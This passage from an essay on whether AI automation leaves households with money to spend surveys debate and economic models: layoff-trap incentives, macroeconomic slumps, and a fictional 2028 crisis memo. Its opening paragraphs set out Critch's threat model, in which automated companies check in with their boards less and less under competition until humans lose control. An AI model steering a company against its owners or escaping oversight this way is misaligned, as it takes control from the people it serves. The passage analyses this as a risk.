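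He also found the ending hard to explain. The automated companies in the story can still get electricity and new factories when they need them. If they acted for human owners, they would put the same effort into food and oxygen once these became scarce. An automated chief executive that saw disaster coming would also warn the board. He concluded that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that individual AI systems fail to do what their owners want.

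Critch replied that a system can serve its owners more or less well, and that competition pushes it to serve them less well. At first an automated chief executive meets the board regularly and adjusts its plans. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the chief executive to check in less often, even after it warns that more of its decisions will go against the board's wishes. Every board would like all boards to keep meeting regularly with their chief executives, but none wants to be the only one that does. Companies with no aim except to acquire more resources then outgrow companies whose owners want something else.

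Christiano answered that a system is already failing its owners badly if it keeps them satisfied from day to day while steering the company in a direction they don't want. He also thought that looking after people would take very little of an advanced economy's resources. Critch agreed about the long run but expected ignoring human needs to be a real advantage early on, when the companies are still competing to get ahead.

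The robot example supports Christiano on the cost of paying people. A fixed payment of 2 tonnes puts a large owner only 5% behind, so a firm can support its owners and still compete. Supervision may be different, because a board that reviews decisions slows every part of the company and has more to review as the company grows. If supervision lowers growth from 25% to 24% a period, an unsupervised rival that starts at the same size will be about one and a half times as large after fifty periods. Under competition, owners could therefore lose control of their companies even if they still receive dividends.

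The outcome also depends on whether property rights are secure. Suppose two owners with 50 robots each work in a mining district that has room for 1,000. One reinvests everything, and the other consumes 10% of her steel. If anyone may dig anywhere, the district fills up after about twelve periods, and the first owner has nearly four fifths of it. If each owner holds legal title to half the district, both end up with 500 robots, the first after about eleven periods and the second after about twenty. Christiano made the related claim that competition over savings does most harm through insecure property rights or war.

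Another commenter argued that governments would intervene. He noted that the United States and China together accounted for more than a quarter of the world economy and that both have regulated companies over much smaller dangers than human extinction. He expected that with honest AI advisers, their leaders would know what was coming, and that they are few enough to reach an agreement. Critch was less confident. His personal estimate, which he did not derive from a model, was a chance of 10% or more that two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out.

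A company that raises its share price may still leave its owners worse off. Another comment gives the example of a shareholder whose company profits by poisoning the town where she lives. Her shares go up but her health gets worse, and a higher dividend gives the company no reason to stop.

Christiano's answer also protects only people who own shares, so how widely households own capital matters as much as whether firms pay out.

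### Possible, likely and lasting

A closed loop is possible only if machines can supply everything it uses, including repairs, power, transport and replacements for outdated designs, and produce more than they use up. Suppose each robot produces 2 tonnes of steel over its life and building a new one takes 1.6 tonnes. If building one took 2.1 tonnes instead, each generation of robots would be smaller than the last. Even one necessary job that only people can do would bring households back into the loop, because the workers need food. If each robot needed 1.6 tonnes of steel plus human work with wages worth 0.4 tonnes, wages would take the entire surplus.

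Renaud and Cockshott concluded in 2016 that robots would not replace people in general until someone built universal robots. Their university's cloth-folding robot weighed a ton and stood on a reinforced floor. Robots have improved a lot since then, but no group of factories yet builds, supplies and repairs itself without people.

The law is a smaller obstacle than the engineering. Companies are legal persons that can own robots and sign contracts, and trading programs already make contracts on their behalf. The mine and the robot factory could therefore run as ordinary companies whose human shareholders always voted to reinvest.

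A loop would arise only if those shareholders preferred more robots to anything the robots could make for them. Most investors eventually want their money back, and a chip maker that finances its own customers today expects them to find customers of their own. But a government may want industrial capacity for its own sake, as Soviet planners did, or an owner may fear that competitors will outgrow her if she takes anything out of the business.

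Shareholders could also drift into an economy in which machines produce for machines without preferring robots. Someone who owns shares in a company that pays nothing out can still sell a few to buy a house, so reinvestment doesn't seem to limit what she can buy. But if every company puts all its steel into robots, there will be none left for houses, however many shares shareholders trade with each other. Alphabet's and Meta's halt to share buybacks during the data-centre build-out shows that owners may tolerate falling payouts for a while if they expect larger ones later, though it is far from a closed loop of machines producing for machines.

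For a loop to last, no one with a right to the steel can ever claim it. People have tried to arrange this with ordinary wealth. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow untouched until the last of his male descendants then living had died. Parliament restricted such trusts in 1800 because it feared the fortune would become enormous. The courts let Thellusson's trust stand, but legal costs and poor management used up most of the growth. When it ended in the 1850s, his heirs received little more than he had left.

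An automated trust might be better managed, but it would still need someone or something to hold title. AI systems generally cannot own property today. A foundation can own property and has no owners itself, but it normally has human trustees and a charter that limits what it may do. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might let a person set up a company, put software in charge of it and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt this would work, partly because many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

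As long as people legally own the machines and mines and courts enforce that ownership, a loop of machines producing for machines lasts only while its owners consent. The owners can vote to pay out the surplus, a government can tax it, and heirs can sell what they inherit. Even if nobody intervenes, the owners can no longer reinvest the surplus once growth has left no room in the mines for more robots. They then have to consume it, waste it or produce less.

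All of this assumes that someone can enforce legal title against the companies that run the mines. In the third version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for food.

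## Two models in which automation removes the customers

No firm today belongs to a closed loop of machines. Nearly all need paying customers, and most customers live on wages, so one might expect firms to protect those wages. According to a popular story, Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day in 1914 so that they could afford his cars.

Ford could not have profited from raising wages just by selling more cars to his own workers. If a company pays a worker an extra $500 and he spends it all on a $500 car, the company has given him a car. Ford's company sold about 200,000 cars a year and had only about 14,000 workers, who could never have bought more than a small part of its output. The higher pay made sense as a way to keep workers, who were quitting so fast that the company had hired about 50,000 people in 1913 to fill those jobs.

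### One firm's share of the lost sales

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which every firm knows that layoffs reduce sales and lays people off anyway. Each of the N identical firms starts with people in all its positions and chooses the share of positions, α, to give to AI. The example values below come from the paper's illustrations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
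|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| w | Wage for one position | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the same work | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | What a firm saves by automating one position | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses for each position automated | 0.35 |
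| k | How quickly it gets harder to fit AI into more positions | 1 |

Suppose the wage is $1. AI does the same work for 30 cents, so automating a position saves the firm 70 cents. The worker who held it loses $1 and gets 30 cents back from a new job or benefits, which leaves her 70 cents poorer. She would have spent half of that on the industry's product, so the industry loses 35 cents of sales.

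All seven firms sell the same product at the same price and split sales equally. The firm that laid her off therefore loses only 5 cents of sales (ℓ/N), and its six rivals together lose the other 30 cents. The rivals' loss is a demand externality, which means lost sales that one firm's layoffs cause for other firms and that the first firm does not count.

Some positions are harder to automate than others. In the model, a firm that has already automated a share α of its positions pays an extra kα to fit AI into the next one. That is 20 cents once it has automated 20% of them and 60 cents once it has automated 60%. The firm stops when this cost and its own lost sales use up the saving:

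s = ℓ/N + kα, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.7 − 0.05 = 65%.

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count all the lost sales:

s = ℓ + kα, so α = (s − ℓ)/k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%.

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points here.

Competition widens the gap because each new competitor reduces the share of the damage that falls on the firm that causes it. A firm with no rivals would automate 35% of positions, two firms would automate 52.5%, and a very large number of firms would automate 70%. This differs from economists' usual expectation that competition makes firms serve their customers better.

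### Why knowing about it doesn't help

The table shows how much a firm's profit changes per position, compared with an industry in which nobody automates.

| | Its six rivals automate 35% | Its six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | +6.1 cents | −2.9 cents |
| The firm automates 65% | +10.6 cents | +1.6 cents |

Whatever its rivals do, the firm earns 4.5 cents more by automating 65% than by automating at the lower rate. All seven firms therefore automate 65% and gain 1.6 cents each, although they would each have gained 6.1 cents if all had kept to the lower rate. Workers lose much more, as their average income falls from $1 to 54.5 cents, compared with 75.5 cents at the lower rate.

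Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excessive automation harms both workers and owners. In this example, both groups are worse off than under the best joint choice, but owners still earn slightly more than they did before AI. Owners would earn less than before only if AI saved little. If it cost 80 cents a position instead of 30, firms would still automate 15% of positions, and each would lose about 3 cents per position.

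The firms also still sell everything they make, because in the model the price falls until buyers take all of it. Suppose, as in the paper's charts, that each firm has one position and buyers other than the industry's workers spend a fixed $10 in total. When firms automate 65% of positions, the price falls by about 12%, workers buy 38% less of the product, and the other buyers buy 13% more. The industry loses revenue but still has customers. More of its goods now go to people whose money comes from elsewhere, an outcome the reassuring argument about firms and households is supposed to rule out.

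In the baseline model, AI does the same work more cheaply but produces nothing extra. This leaves out one of the main benefits of automation, so the model can make automation look worse than it is. In the example, even a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income only half as much as a dollar of profit would ban all automation.

The paper also considers AI that produces more than the worker it replaces. Each firm then has another reason to automate, because extra output wins it a larger market share. When every firm does the same, market shares stay the same, the price falls, and the gap widens. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure counts money and so understates what buyers gain from cheaper goods.

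### Basic income, taxes and shares

In the March version of the paper, an automation tax is the only policy that closes the gap completely. A basic income and a tax on profits fail because they don't change what a firm gains or loses by automating one more position. Replacing laid-off workers' wages or giving workers shares does change that, but in the paper these policies only narrow the gap.

A basic income gives people the same amount whether or not a firm lays anyone off. The industry sells more, but the firm still saves 70 cents and loses 5 cents by automating the next position, so it still automates 65%. Higher profits might attract more firms, which would widen the gap. But a basic income does give households money to spend, which is all that premise 4 requires. The paper's objection is that firms would still automate too much, even though people would be better off.

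A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes a quarter of a firm's profit, the choice that maximizes the whole profit also maximizes the three quarters the firm keeps.

Payments to laid-off workers are more effective because they directly replace lost wages. If new jobs and benefits replaced 80% of lost wages instead of 30%, the industry would lose only 10 cents of sales per position. Firms would automate 69% of positions, slightly more than before, and the best joint rate would be 60%. The gap would therefore shrink from 30 points to 9, and automation would do much less harm.

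Giving workers shares in their firms does little to limit automation. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate about 61% of positions, because rivals would still bear most of the sales lost to each layoff. A firm would not share its profits voluntarily, because it would get back only about 7 cents of each dollar. Workers would spend half of the dollar on the industry's product, and the firm would receive a seventh of that.

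Firms could also agree to automate less. If four of the seven did, the best automation rate for the four would be 50%, and the other three would stay at 65%. Each member would gain by leaving the agreement, and competition law might well forbid it.

The automation tax charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose, which is 30 cents per automated position in the example. The firm now stops after automating 35% of positions, when the 70 cents saved by automating one more equals the 30 cents of tax, 5 cents of its own lost sales and 35 cents for the difficulty of automating it.

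Whether owners gain from the tax depends on who gets the revenue. If the government returns it to the firms, they earn the full 6.1 cents. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on displaced workers. If the government shared it equally among all the industry's workers, their average income would be 86 cents instead of 54.5, but firms would earn only about 0.9 cents, less than the 1.6 cents they earn with no tax. Owners might then oppose the tax, even though it is meant to protect them from the effects of competing with each other.

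The government would also have to count automated positions, which is hard when AI does half of one person's job and a tenth of another's. And if only one country imposed the tax, some firms could automate elsewhere.

### A slump or a boom

A single industry can lose sales while the rest of the economy prospers, so the larger question is whether automation can reduce spending everywhere at once. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy of workers and owners. Workers spend all their income. Owners, whom the paper takes to be the richest tenth of households, save part of theirs, and the share they save rises as they get richer. In the paper's numerical example, AI takes over more tasks and the labour share falls from 60% to 57% of income.

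Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) unchanged. Output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Workers spend all 60, so firms can sell the other 40 only if owners consume it or someone invests it. In the model, investment and owners' consumption depend on owners' income and the interest rate. At the old interest rate, their total equals owners' income only when that income is 40. Owners now receive 43% of output, so their income is 40 only if output falls to 93, which leaves workers with 53.

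Owners' income stays the same. Workers bear the entire loss, and their spending falls by about 12%. On the paper's figures, employment falls by about 13%, because firms need fewer people for each unit of output and also sell less.

On the same figures, automation makes a task about 23% cheaper. Firms that adopt it still sell about a fifth more than before, while the others sell 7% to 8% less. If automation cut costs by less than 7%, even the firms that automated would sell less than before. Each firm automates to increase its own sales, but together they reduce total sales, which Fornaro and Wolf call a paradox of productivity.

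Suppose instead that the central bank adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed. The same AI then raises output by 10% in the long run. Workers receive 57% of 110, or 62.7, which is more than the 60 they started with, although owners gain far more. Building the extra machines takes years, and workers consume less in the meantime.

Fornaro and Wolf call their assumed 10% gain highly speculative. They chose it as a compromise between one estimate of about 1% over a decade and much higher ones. Workers' total income recovers only if output rises by more than about 5%, since 57% of 105.3 is 60. With a 3% gain, workers would get 58.7 and be worse off even at full employment.

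The more the labour share falls, the more output must rise to keep workers' total income from falling. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that in the most extreme of three scenarios published by Anthropic, the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Output would then have to rise by a third. The scenario assumes growth of 15% a year, so this would take a little over two years. But growth that fast is possible only if somebody buys the output. In Fornaro and Wolf's model with a fixed interest rate, the same fall in the labour share would reduce output by 27%.

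Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump. AI could also raise demand, for example by speeding up scientific discovery and making people more optimistic about future growth.

### Early inflation and low interest rates

The first difficulty in keeping everyone employed is inflation, which many people would not expect from a technology that makes production cheaper. Kevin Warsh, who was expected to become chair of the Federal Reserve when the paper appeared, had argued that AI would push prices down.

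To see why Fornaro and Wolf disagree about the early years, suppose that AI raises output from 100 to 101 in its first year and reduces the labour share from 60% to 58.5%. Workers' total real pay then falls from 60 to 59.1, so firms will employ all of them only if real pay per worker falls by about 1.5%. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise faster than wages. If the central bank prevents this inflation, unemployment rises instead.

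Later, as firms build more machines and productivity rises further, the pressure on prices reverses, and inflation in the paper's simulation ends up slightly below target. Warsh could therefore be right about the later years. The early problem is worst when AI is good enough to replace people but saves little money by doing so.

The second problem is that interest rates may not be able to fall far enough. At first, firms' spending on new machines supports demand, and the central bank has to raise rates. When that investment boom ends, workers' smaller share of income leaves consumption weak, and the central bank has to cut rates to keep people employed. It cannot cut them much below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. If zero is still too high, output stays below what the economy could produce. Firms then have little reason to invest, which makes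 the slump worse.

The simulation reaches this limit rather easily because it starts with a real interest rate of only 0.5% on safe bonds and, for simplicity, does not let the real rate fall below zero. An actual central bank has more room, since with inflation at 2%, a nominal interest rate of zero means a real rate of −2%. MacDonell, a commentator quoted by the financial website Finviz, also argues that the United States is far from this situation and that the Federal Reserve can still cut rates if it needs to.

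Fornaro and Wolf propose that the government subsidise wages and pay for it with a tax on owners. In their example, a subsidy of 5% of the wage bill would cost 3% of output and bring workers' share back up from 57% to 60%. Workers would have more to spend, and firms would pay less for each worker, which would hold prices down. But if the subsidy comes when everyone already has a job, higher consumption leaves less for investment, and the economy builds its new machines more slowly.

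### What owners do with the money

Both results depend on owners spending less than the workers whose income they gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume in their baseline that owners buy none of the industry's product. That assumption is extreme, but relaxing it has a modest effect. If owners spent half of their profits on the product, firms would still automate about 61% of positions. The gap closes only as owners' spending on the product approaches everything they earn.

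MacDonell objects more broadly that production creates income, which has to go to someone who will probably spend or invest it. Production creates income for someone by definition, but the dispute is about whether that person will spend or invest it. If an owner puts an extra $1,000 in the bank and a firm borrows it to build a warehouse, the builders get the money and spend it. If no firm wants to borrow it, the money sits idle and somebody sells $1,000 less. Lower interest rates are supposed to encourage borrowing, which is why Fornaro and Wolf's result changes so completely when the central bank acts.

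Investment can make up for missing consumers for some time, as it did in China after 2008. But firms normally invest because they expect customers. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht quotes an argument that investing in AI makes sense only "if there is income to buy the things the AI is generating". He was criticising a different account, a fictional 2028 economic crisis in which AI investment keeps growing while consumers lose their incomes.

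Fornaro and Wolf's model already incorporates his point. With a fixed interest rate, cheaper production encourages investment and weaker expected sales discourage it by the same amount, so investment doesn't change. The data-centre build-out of 2026 looks different, since investment has soared. This spending may be supporting demand now, as the early boom does in their model, with the weak period still to come.

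*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when saving from capital income becomes enough to pay for further automation. Until then, layoffs could slow automation by reducing how much workers can save, but afterwards automation could continue without their savings. Firms would still need someone to buy what the machines make, unless the owners were content to keep building more machines.

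Albrecht also argues that such a spiral would slow on its own, because prices fall when supply grows and people then buy more. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the price already falls and all the goods are sold. The lower price doesn't help the firms, which have lost revenue, and it only partly makes up for workers' lost income. Across a whole economy, falling prices help workers only if wages don't fall with them. Albrecht's point does count against any prediction that goods will pile up unsold.

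### New jobs and other industries

The most important number in *The AI Layoff Trap* may be η, the share of lost wages that new jobs and benefits replace. If η is 1, firms automate as much as is best for their joint profit. If it is above 1, because automation leads people into better-paid work, firms automate too little, since each ignores the customers it creates for the others. With η at 1.2, for example, firms would automate 71% of positions, although 80% would be best for their joint profit.

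Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η is usually below 1, and they cite evidence that people who lose their jobs suffer large and lasting earnings losses. That evidence is about individuals, but demand depends on total wages. A laid-off typist may never earn as much again, even if her former employer's growth creates a well-paid job for someone else. The American labour share stayed stable for over a century despite many such losses. History therefore supports the layoff trap less than the evidence on individual earnings suggests.

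AI could still be different, and the difference might show in a recession. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports that Jason Furman, an economist who took part in a discussion in November 2026, feared that companies would lay people off in a downturn and never rehire them. In the model, η would then stay low for years.

New jobs also matter in a model without a slump. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) assumes that prices adjust until everything sells. Automation can still lower household consumption in the long run if it makes existing equipment obsolete, makes it harder for people to move into skilled work, and its profits go to a few owners. Consumption rises if productivity gains are larger and ownership is wider. It also rises substantially, with the same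 amount of automation, if AI helps people move into skilled work. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the good and bad cases, but this is weak evidence about which side the country is on because he chose several of the key numbers as scenarios instead of estimating them.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a more dangerous version, in which layoffs reduce sales and shrink other firms' profit margins, and those firms then automate faster to save money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model has no such spiral, because in its baseline a firm automates 65% whatever its rivals do. The 2026 paper also argues that well-paid workers matter out of proportion to their number, because they do much of the spending and have the jobs most exposed to AI.

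Modeling the economy as a single industry can understate or overstate the loss of customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe it understates the loss, since a laid-off worker also spends less on everything else, and the firms that lose her business may lay off people too. But in the model, any money that leaves the industry is also lost. If an airline's owners spend their higher profits on restaurants, the airline's sales don't recover, but the restaurants hire people. Whether the whole economy loses customers depends on how much owners spend and invest across all industries, which a one-industry model cannot show.

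Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later softened their wording slightly. In March they wrote that only an automation tax could correct the problem. In the abstract that Ganz (2026) quoted in August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, they wrote that such a tax can correct it, and described the model as one of a "transitioning economy". They still maintained that basic income, profit taxes and worker shares cannot. According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas has also denied that the paper prophesies economic collapse. He says its point is that the trouble starts with the incentive to automate, which is earlier than most of the debate assumes.

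That incentive doesn't depend on AI. Ganz, a political writer, recognises in it Karl Marx's idea that competition forces each firm to do things that damage the system all firms rely on.

### Why no single firm protects its customers' income

Suppose a supermarket chain pays a cashier $35,000 a year and can replace her with machines that cost $10,000. She spends $4,000 a year in its shops, on goods that cost the chain $3,000. Even if she never shops there again, the chain loses $1,000 of profit and saves $25,000. The layoff would be profitable unless the chain lost at least twenty-five customers like her.

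The chain depends on its customers for all its revenue, yet it has no reason to preserve this customer's income. Because firms live on sales (premise 1), the chain has a reason to offer people with money something they will buy. But it has hardly any reason to make sure they have money, because most of what they spend goes to other firms. Premise 4, that households in general have money to spend, therefore needs support other than firms' dependence on sales.

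A firm without competitors would automate less, but in the example it would still automate 35% of positions, because it considers its workers' spending only as far as that spending adds to its profit. Investors who own shares in every firm, as many people now do through index funds, have a similar interest in limiting automation. But a fund that pressed competing firms to stop cutting costs would risk breaking competition law. And in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, owners as a group lose no income, so they might not press for less automation.

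Central banks and governments can protect spending across the economy, and they may act for reasons unrelated to any firm's sales. They are less certain to act in time. In the November discussion, Paul Krugman expected no new government spending or tax cuts if the AI investment boom collapsed within two years, because the White House and Congress would not agree. Furman declined to predict what President Trump would do, but thought he might want to sign stimulus cheques.

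## Who can still pay: American household spending

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini (2026) published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. It set off a public argument about whether AI would leave American households with money to spend. Citrini called the memo a scenario, not a prediction. The post that launched it got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo contributed to that week's fall in share prices.

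### A crisis in 2028

The story starts with layoffs in early 2026, when AI agents become good enough to do much office work. Profits rise, and firms spend them on more AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year loses her job, searches for six months, then drives for Uber for $45,000 a year. So many people do the same that pay also falls for existing drivers. Office workers who still have jobs save more in case they are laid off next.

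Companies that sell to households then lose sales. To protect their profits, they buy more AI and lay off more people, who in turn spend less. Citrini calls this a "feedback loop with no natural brake". It uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | Share prices peak, and job openings fall below 5.5 million |
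| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000, and software companies default on loans |
| November 2027 | Share prices crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, and shares are 38% below their peak |

Loans to software companies go bad because their customers write their own software with AI and cancel their subscriptions. Life insurers had put households' savings into those loans, so the losses reach ordinary families. Investors then start to doubt that $13 trillion of American mortgages will be repaid, since many well-paid borrowers no longer earn what they did when they bought their homes.

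Some of the numbers in Citrini's story are too small to cause the collapse it describes. In the story, San Francisco house prices in June 2028 are 11% lower than a year earlier. A family that bought a $1 million house there a year earlier, with the 20% deposit Citrini assumes, now has a house worth $890,000 and owes at most $800,000. If the family sells, it loses most of its deposit but can repay the loan, so the lender loses nothing unless prices fall much further.

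Citrini also estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending (spending on non-essentials) by 3 to 4%. By its figures, white-collar workers do about 75% of that spending, so if 2% of them stopped it altogether, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest of the estimated drop would have to come from layoffs among the best paid, or from people who still have jobs cutting back out of fear.

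### Where the lost wages go

Johnson (2026), in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?*, thinks the loop is self-limiting. He argues that companies invest because they expect sales, so a collapse in household spending would also stop them from buying AI.

Citrini had anticipated this objection. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. A company with falling sales has even more reason to make this change. Johnson's brake should slow spending on data centres, which take years to pay for themselves, but it is weaker for AI that saves money straight away. It would eventually slow that spending too, because a company can save each salary only once.

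Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, examines what happens to the money that workers lose. In Citrini's example, a company's payroll falls by $30 million. As long as sales hold up, half of that goes to the AI supplier and half to the company's owners. They can spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. Citadel accepts that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but maintains that they still spend some of it.

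Citadel also points out that, under national accounting rules, measured output can rise only if some part of final demand rises too, so "Ghost GDP" is a misleading name. But Citrini's scenario doesn't break this rule, because GDP grows while firms invest heavily in AI and shrinks once the recession starts.

The rule also does not support premise 4, that households in general have money to spend. It requires only that somebody buys the output, and the buyers could be investing firms or the government. An economy could satisfy Citadel's rule while most of its households had less to spend every year.

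Citadel lists what a lasting collapse in demand would require: faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of workers, no help from the government, little new investment and unlimited computing power. These conditions seem too strict, since in Fornaro and Wolf's model a three-percentage-point fall in the labour share is enough for a slump if the central bank doesn't cut interest rates. The point about computing is stronger, because firms that replace people quickly bid up the price of computing until some people are cheaper than the machines. The rise in computer prices during the data-centre build-out fits this argument.

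Another reply is that AI makes things cheaper, so people can live as well on lower pay. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of farming, which once provided 30 to 40% of jobs and now provides 2 to 5%, while people found other kinds of work. This is a good answer over several decades. But prices would have to fall by three quarters to make up for the pay Citrini's product manager lost, and her mortgage payments would not fall at all.

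Axios doubts that Washington would do nothing while unemployment rose. In April 2020, when the pandemic pushed American unemployment to 14.8%, total household income went up because the government sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Households could keep spending even though many had lost their wages. But Congress knew the emergency would pass and let the $600 supplement lapse that summer, whereas supporting people whose jobs never came back would mean paying them for the rest of their lives.

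### American households in late 2026

American household consumption was still growing at an annual rate of 4.2% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026. In Citrini's story, long-term interest rates start to fall sharply after October 2026 because bond investors expect consumers to cut back. Actual long-term rates had risen by about a percentage point over the previous year. However, the story's recession comes in 2027, so good figures for 2026 don't refute it.

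Unemployment was 4.28% when Citadel wrote its reply in February, and job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. Citadel also found that the share of people who used AI at work every day was barely changing. That evidence is now old for a technology that changes this fast, but later research on jobs is also fairly reassuring about workers as a whole.

Young people are the exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. In the August 2026 update of their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they found no widespread displacement. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, was 19% below that of their peers. In the first version, a year earlier, they had put the gap at 13%.

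AI is a plausible cause, because the first version found the decline mainly in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself, and much less where it helps a person do it. Other possible causes are technology companies' unusually heavy hiring in 2021 and the higher interest rates they then faced, which would both have hurt applicants for their junior jobs.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, consumer spending would barely fall. Households headed by someone under 25 account for only about 3% of it. If a fifth of their spending depends on the most exposed jobs and 19% of that fifth disappeared, total consumption would fall by about 0.1%. The finding matters more as an early sign of what might happen to older workers.

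The labour share is a more worrying measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of around 60%, which comes from a broader measure. The Bureau's series has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could have had much effect, so AI at most adds to an existing decline. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, quotes Bank of America Institute analysts who wrote in February that recent productivity gains had gone mainly to profits.

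Lichtenberg also reports a comparison with what the economic historian Robert Allen calls Engels' pause. Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Factories found buyers among the better-off and abroad, their owners invested much of the profit, and there was no sixty-year slump. Allen thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s.

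That is probably a more realistic way for premise 4 to weaken than Citrini's crash. Most households would still have money and would spend a little more each year, but their share of the economy's output would keep shrinking, without a recession to make firms or governments notice.

### Spending after a job loss

Economists can directly measure how quickly people cut their spending after losing a job. *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), by Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, uses anonymised JPMorgan Chase account records to track the monthly income and spending of people who received unemployment benefits by direct deposit. These records are more accurate than surveys, which rely on people remembering what they spent.

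Spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6% when people lost their jobs, then by less than 1% a month while they received unemployment benefits. When the benefits ran out, usually after about six months, spending dropped by another 12%. Someone still out of work by then was spending roughly a fifth less than before losing their job.

The second drop is more surprising because people knew, or could easily have found out, when their benefits would end, yet most did not cut back gradually to avoid it. Ganong and Noel conclude that people plan ahead less than standard economic models assume. They also estimate that extending benefits does four times as much to steady people's spending as raising the weekly amount.

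These results make the collapse Citrini describes look less likely, at least from job losses alone. If unemployment rose from 4.3% to 10.2%, another 5.9% of the workforce would be out of work. If each of these people spent a fifth less, total consumption would fall by about 1.2%. Even if they had been spending twice as much as the average person, consumption would fall by only 2.4%. A deeper slump would need falling pay, falling share prices or fear among people who still had jobs.

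But most people in the study could expect to find similar work again. Someone whose profession has disappeared has much less reason to spend her savings while she looks for a job. Unemployment benefits also replace little of a high salary. California, where many of Citrini's software workers live, has long paid at most $450 a week, which is only 13% of the almost $3,500 a week the product manager earned. She may have savings that most people in the study lacked, which is why Citrini expects well-paid people to keep spending for two or three quarters before they cut back.

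### Income from work, ownership and the state

How much a household would lose if wages fell depends on where its income comes from. The table gives approximate figures for the years just before the pandemic, based on Congressional Budget Office studies of household income. Income here is before tax and includes benefits such as health insurance.

| Source of income | Middle fifth of households | Top 1% |
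|---|---|---|
| Work for an employer | About 65% | About 35% |
| Businesses, dividends, interest and gains from selling assets | About 7% | About 60% |
| Public payments, such as Social Security and Medicare | About 20% | About 1% |
| Private pensions and other income | About 8% | A few per cent |

If all wages halved and nothing else changed, a typical middle-income household would lose about a third of its income. A household in the top 1% would lose about a sixth, and it would probably get much of that back as higher profits.

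The averages for the middle fifth combine households with very different sources of income. A retired couple may live almost entirely on Social Security and a pension, while a couple in their thirties may live almost entirely on wages. Public payments let the retired couple keep spending whatever happens to jobs, as long as the government can still fund them. It now does so largely by taxing wages, including those of the younger couple.

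Even rich households depend on work more than the table suggests. Many own a law firm, a medical practice or a car dealership, and its profit appears in the statistics as business income. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues, 2019) found that the profits of such firms fell by about three quarters when the owner retired or died unexpectedly. Most of the profit had therefore come from the owner's skill and contacts. AI could threaten this income just as it threatens salaries.

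Shares provide income whether or not their owner works. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of household-held shares, and the poorer half own about 1%. If automation turned $100 of wages into dividends, close to $90 would go to the richest tenth and about $1 to the poorer half.

### The top tenth's share of spending

Citrini writes, without naming a source, that the top 10% of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. The best-known estimate comes from Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics. He put the share at 49.2% in the second quarter of 2025, the highest in his data, which begin in 1989. In the mid-1990s it was a little over a third. Households in this group earn roughly $250,000 a year or more.

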